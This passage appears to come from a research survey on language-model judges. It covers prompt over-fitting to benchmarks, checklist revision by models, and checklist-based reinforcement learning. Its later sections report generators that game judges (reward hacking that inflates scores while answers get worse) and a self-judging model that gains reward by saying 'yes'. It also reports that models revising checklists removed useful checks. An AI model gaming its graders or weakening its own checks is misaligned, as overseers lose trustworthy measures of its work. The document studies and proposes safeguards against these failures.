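Many published gains are no larger than this. For example, DecompEval's sub-answers added 0.027 on average. A reader can't judge such a gain without knowing how many versions the researchers tried.

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) tried several prompts on SummEval itself and found that changing the prompt greatly affected the correlations, especially for ranking whole systems, but rarely improved them.

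The same selection happens across papers, because researchers build on methods that did well on SummEval and Topical-Chat and abandon the others. Even if each team runs its method only once, the field has tried many versions on the same 100 articles and 60 conversations. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-4 write a checklist from SummEval's definitions of its dimensions, then tested it on SummEval. *MILE-RefHumEval* (2026) still compares its judge with G-Eval on SummEval's 1,600 summaries, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes its prompts from the original SummEval and Topical-Chat papers. The ratings have also been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

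Testing the chosen prompt on held-out data removes the inflation within a single study. In *HPSS*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) searched for good judge prompts by varying eight features, including the rating scale, the number of worked examples and the order of the parts. They tested up to 71 of the 12,960 possible combinations on half of each dataset, then measured the best one on the other half. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the average correlation on the unseen half was 0.560 on SummEval, up from 0.454 with a standard prompt, and 0.697 on Topical-Chat, up from 0.511. The search also beat the best prompt from *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), which reached 0.528 and 0.604 with 20 ratings per text, while the HPSS prompt used one.

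Splitting one dataset can't show whether the prompt works on others. Wen and colleagues also tested this by using a prompt found on one dataset to judge the same dimension on another.

| Dimension and test data | Standard prompt | Prompt found on another dataset | Prompt found on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, HANNA | 0.459 | 0.516 (from SummEval) | 0.538 |
| Coherence, SummEval | 0.449 | 0.505 (from HANNA) | 0.559 |
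| Relevance, HANNA | 0.447 | 0.484 (from SummEval) | 0.586 |
| Relevance, SummEval | 0.451 | 0.556 (from HANNA) | 0.542 |
| Engagingness, HANNA | 0.430 | 0.518 (from Topical-Chat) | 0.545 |
| Engagingness, Topical-Chat | 0.635 | 0.737 (from HANNA) | 0.760 |
| Naturalness, restaurants | 0.311 | 0.411 (from Topical-Chat) | 0.444 |
| Naturalness, Topical-Chat | 0.497 | 0.566 (from restaurants) | 0.635 |
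| Mean | 0.460 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

About two-thirds of the gain carried over. The other third may be over-fitting, or the prompt may have legitimately adapted to what one dataset's raters mean by "relevance", which can differ between datasets. But if a paper tests only on the other half of the same dataset, its reported improvement will include that third.

The split also has to keep all the summaries of one article, or all the replies to one conversation, on the same side. Otherwise the search can adapt to an article or conversation that reappears in the test set.

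### Prompts that suit one judge

The best settings in HPSS also depended on the judge. Ten worked examples tended to help GPT-4o-mini and hurt Qwen2.5-14B, although the effect varied a lot between tasks. A prompt tuned with one judge, or a question bank such as SESSE's that comes from one judge's mistakes, may therefore work less well with another.

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompt of a model that answered Swiss law exam questions and left the judge's prompt unchanged. In each of six rounds, the answering model criticized answers that had scored worse than those from the original prompt, then edited the prompt. They did this once with scores from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with scores from a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. They tuned on 300 questions and tested on 2,541 others.

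| Model writing the answers | Strict judge: original prompt | Strict judge: tuned with strict | Strict judge: tuned with lenient | Lenient judge: original prompt | Lenient judge: tuned with strict | Lenient judge: tuned with lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
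| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

Prompts tuned with the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points when the strict judge scored the answers. Prompts tuned with the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 points when the lenient judge scored the answers, a smaller gain for all four models. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that strict feedback makes prompts over-fit to the strict judge, and they recommend tuning with a lenient one.

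The table doesn't quite support this explanation. A prompt over-fitted to the strict judge should do especially well with that judge, but for three of the four models, the prompt tuned with the lenient judge did better with the strict judge too. It seems more likely that the strict judge's feedback led to worse prompts, over-fitted to individual exam questions. One of them contained instructions about tax rules for general partnerships, while a prompt tuned with the lenient judge told the model to identify the type of question and choose a structure to match. Two judges are also too few to show whether strictness was the cause, and their average scores on gpt-oss-120b's original answers were only about a point apart.

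Prompts tuned with the help of one judge can also score well with others. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), Llama 3.3 guided the search and gave the resulting prompts an average score of 4.68, compared with 4.50 for prompts from a rival method. Judges from other model families then scored the same outputs, and all of them also rated the tuned prompts above the rival's. These judges had reference answers, which probably left them less room to differ.

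### Letting a model revise its own checklist

Asgari and colleagues tested the effect of asking a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguities, using their reports about cloud security. They started with two checklists, the researcher's own and one that Claude Opus 5.5 had improved using 36 labelled reports. Three Claude models each revised both checklists over four rounds without seeing any more labels.

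The second checklist included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. To test that question, the researchers added 12 reports that omitted a weakness the checklist's author had not known about.

| Reviser and rule | Researcher's checklist: correct reports passed (97.2% at the start) | Improved checklist: unforeseen omissions caught (100% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
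| Opus, any change (two runs) | 5.6%, 11.1% | 25.0%, 8.3% |
| Sonnet, any change | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku, any change | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deletions and mergers | 97.2% or higher | 100% |

The revisions made the first checklist too strict, mostly by requiring reports to recommend a fix, which the task didn't ask for. They made the second too lenient about omissions. Opus deleted the open question as "vague" for nearly every system, and Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of weaknesses it predicted. In both cases the revisions moved the checklist towards the model's own standard for a good report.

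Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, while only two had wrongly failed a correct report. The models were therefore removing useful checks and keeping harmful ones.

The damage also appeared on texts with human labels. On RAGTruth, a checklist improved with labels passed 71.4% of faithful responses, and two rounds of revision by Opus lowered this to 48.2%. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 58.8%.

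Having the model test its own work didn't help. In another experiment, the model wrote test reports and gave each an intended verdict. A judge then graded the reports, and the model revised the checklist wherever the judge's verdict differed from the intended one. The verdicts matched on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, but the checklist passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had written the tests to the same mistaken standard as the checklist. By contrast, one revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised that pass rate to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

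Even that revision shows signs of over-fitting. The labelled reports covered four of the 12 cloud systems. The improved checklist passed 18 of 24 correct reports about the other eight systems and, by inference, 11 or 12 of the 12 about the labelled four. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction that over-fitting would produce.

Asgari and colleagues then tried treating each revision like a change to software, which has to pass a test before anyone accepts it. Their most reliable gate combines two sets of rules:

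- It freezes every check that came from a person or from labels, and blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports.
- It blocks the deletion of any check that is the only one to catch some labelled flaw, and blocks any new check that fails a labelled correct report.

With this gate, nine of the ten series that had allowed edits beyond deletions stayed within 5 points of their starting quality on the eight evaluation systems. In the tenth, a series by Sonnet, the gate accepted a rewritten check as a new one, and the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On SummEdits, the gate recovered only about half of the loss, partly because the useful lessons were clauses inside longer checks.

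In most cases the gate left the checklist about as good as before, which leaving the checklist alone would have done with no extra work. A gate is worth using only when the checklist has to change, for instance to cover a new kind of fault, and the study has little evidence that gated revisions improve it. The clearest improvement was on RAGTruth, where a version of the gate without the freeze raised the share of faithful responses passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and caught slightly more of the unfaithful ones.

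### Training a generator against the judge

Developers increasingly use checklists as rewards in reinforcement learning. The generator writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores each against a checklist, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge stays the same, but training increasingly adapts the generator's responses to it, which can expose weaknesses that ordinary texts never would.

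This training can produce real improvements. The model that Dash and colleagues trained on checklist scores reached 85.0% on IFEval after longer training, 11 points above its starting level. A program grades that benchmark, so the model couldn't have gained by exploiting a judge's errors. Using that program as the reward would have given 88.9%. The model also got slightly better at mathematics, which wasn't part of the training. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied checklists to the model's reasoning as well as scoring its final answer. Across five models, the new reward won 8 to 11 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against training on the final answer alone. GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, so some of this gain could reflect the preferences of language models.

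Researchers who have looked for exploitation have found a lot of it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored its answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

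Using a better judge reduces over-fitting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models check criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

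A checklist can also reward bad answers when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the generator before and after it was trained with gpt-oss-120b. Using the checklist, the models preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It's much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can be bad, and about 90% of the checklist's weight was for including things, such as facts or disclaimers, while less than 9% was for avoiding mistakes or unwanted material.

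*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the answers. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the total as the decision to send someone to hospital, and it's far easier to produce. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score on the usual HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the response suits the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

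To test this explanation, the researchers kept every criterion word for word but grouped related ones, counting a group only if the response met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. How the answers are combined therefore matters, but most of the loss remained, and the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain much of it.

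The harm also depends on the kind of text. In the same study, two judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, but they almost always preferred the trained model on creative and other writing tasks.

The worst results come from letting the generator be its own judge. When Dash and colleagues did this without precautions, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model could raise its reward just by becoming more likely to answer "yes".

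### Safeguards and the labels they need

Several safeguards need no human labels. Yang and colleagues ignore a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that the generator can't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria hidden, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training, and 30.1% on medical ones, compared with 28.2%. However, ordinary training peaked at 67.5% on science around step 200, so stopping there would have scored about ten points higher than hiding criteria and training to the end.

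The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. A stronger judge can detect the peak, but Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. The generator writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and a program computes how probable those answers are with and without the checklist there:

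gap = average log-probability without the checklist − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the generator learns to write, unprompted, what the checklist asks for. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the leading models' score. But those models scored with the same checklist, so the gap can't reveal a fault in the checklist. In the runs with the stronger training judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the checklist preferred the original generator.

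Grouping the criteria needs no labels either. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

| Safeguard | Human labels used | What it can miss |
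|---|---|---|
| Search for prompts on half the data and test on the rest | Half of each dataset, though about 100 texts worked nearly as well | Differences between this dataset and others |
| Improve the checklist from labelled mistakes | 36 to 48 pass/fail labels | Faults that no labelled text has |
| Test each revision on labelled texts | 36 to 48 | Damage to other kinds of text |
| Freeze trusted checks and screen each change | 46 or 48 on the public datasets; labels for every system in the security task | Lessons contained in part of a check |
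| Allow only deletions and mergers | None | Merged checks that are stricter than the originals |
| Hide random criteria during training | None | Requirements that aren't on the checklist |
| Group the criteria | None | Faults that no criterion or condition covers |
| Stop when the gap stops closing | None | Faults in the checklist |
| Give a generator that judges itself labelled examples | Item-by-item labels, which a program supplied for IFEval | Mistakes unlike those in the examples |

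The safeguards that don't use labels make a checklist harder to exploit, but they can't establish that its criteria are the right ones. A few dozen labels can help a surprising amount with that, as the 36 labelled security reports did.

Measuring the result takes more labels. If a checklist passes 18 of 24 good texts, its true pass rate on good texts could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 90%. The labels also have to be ones that weren't used to improve the checklist. On SummEdits, Asgari and colleagues used the same 46 labelled summaries to improve the checklist and to test later revisions. One revision passed only one fewer good summary in that test and was accepted, but on 100 other summaries, the share of good ones it passed fell by about 20 percentage points.
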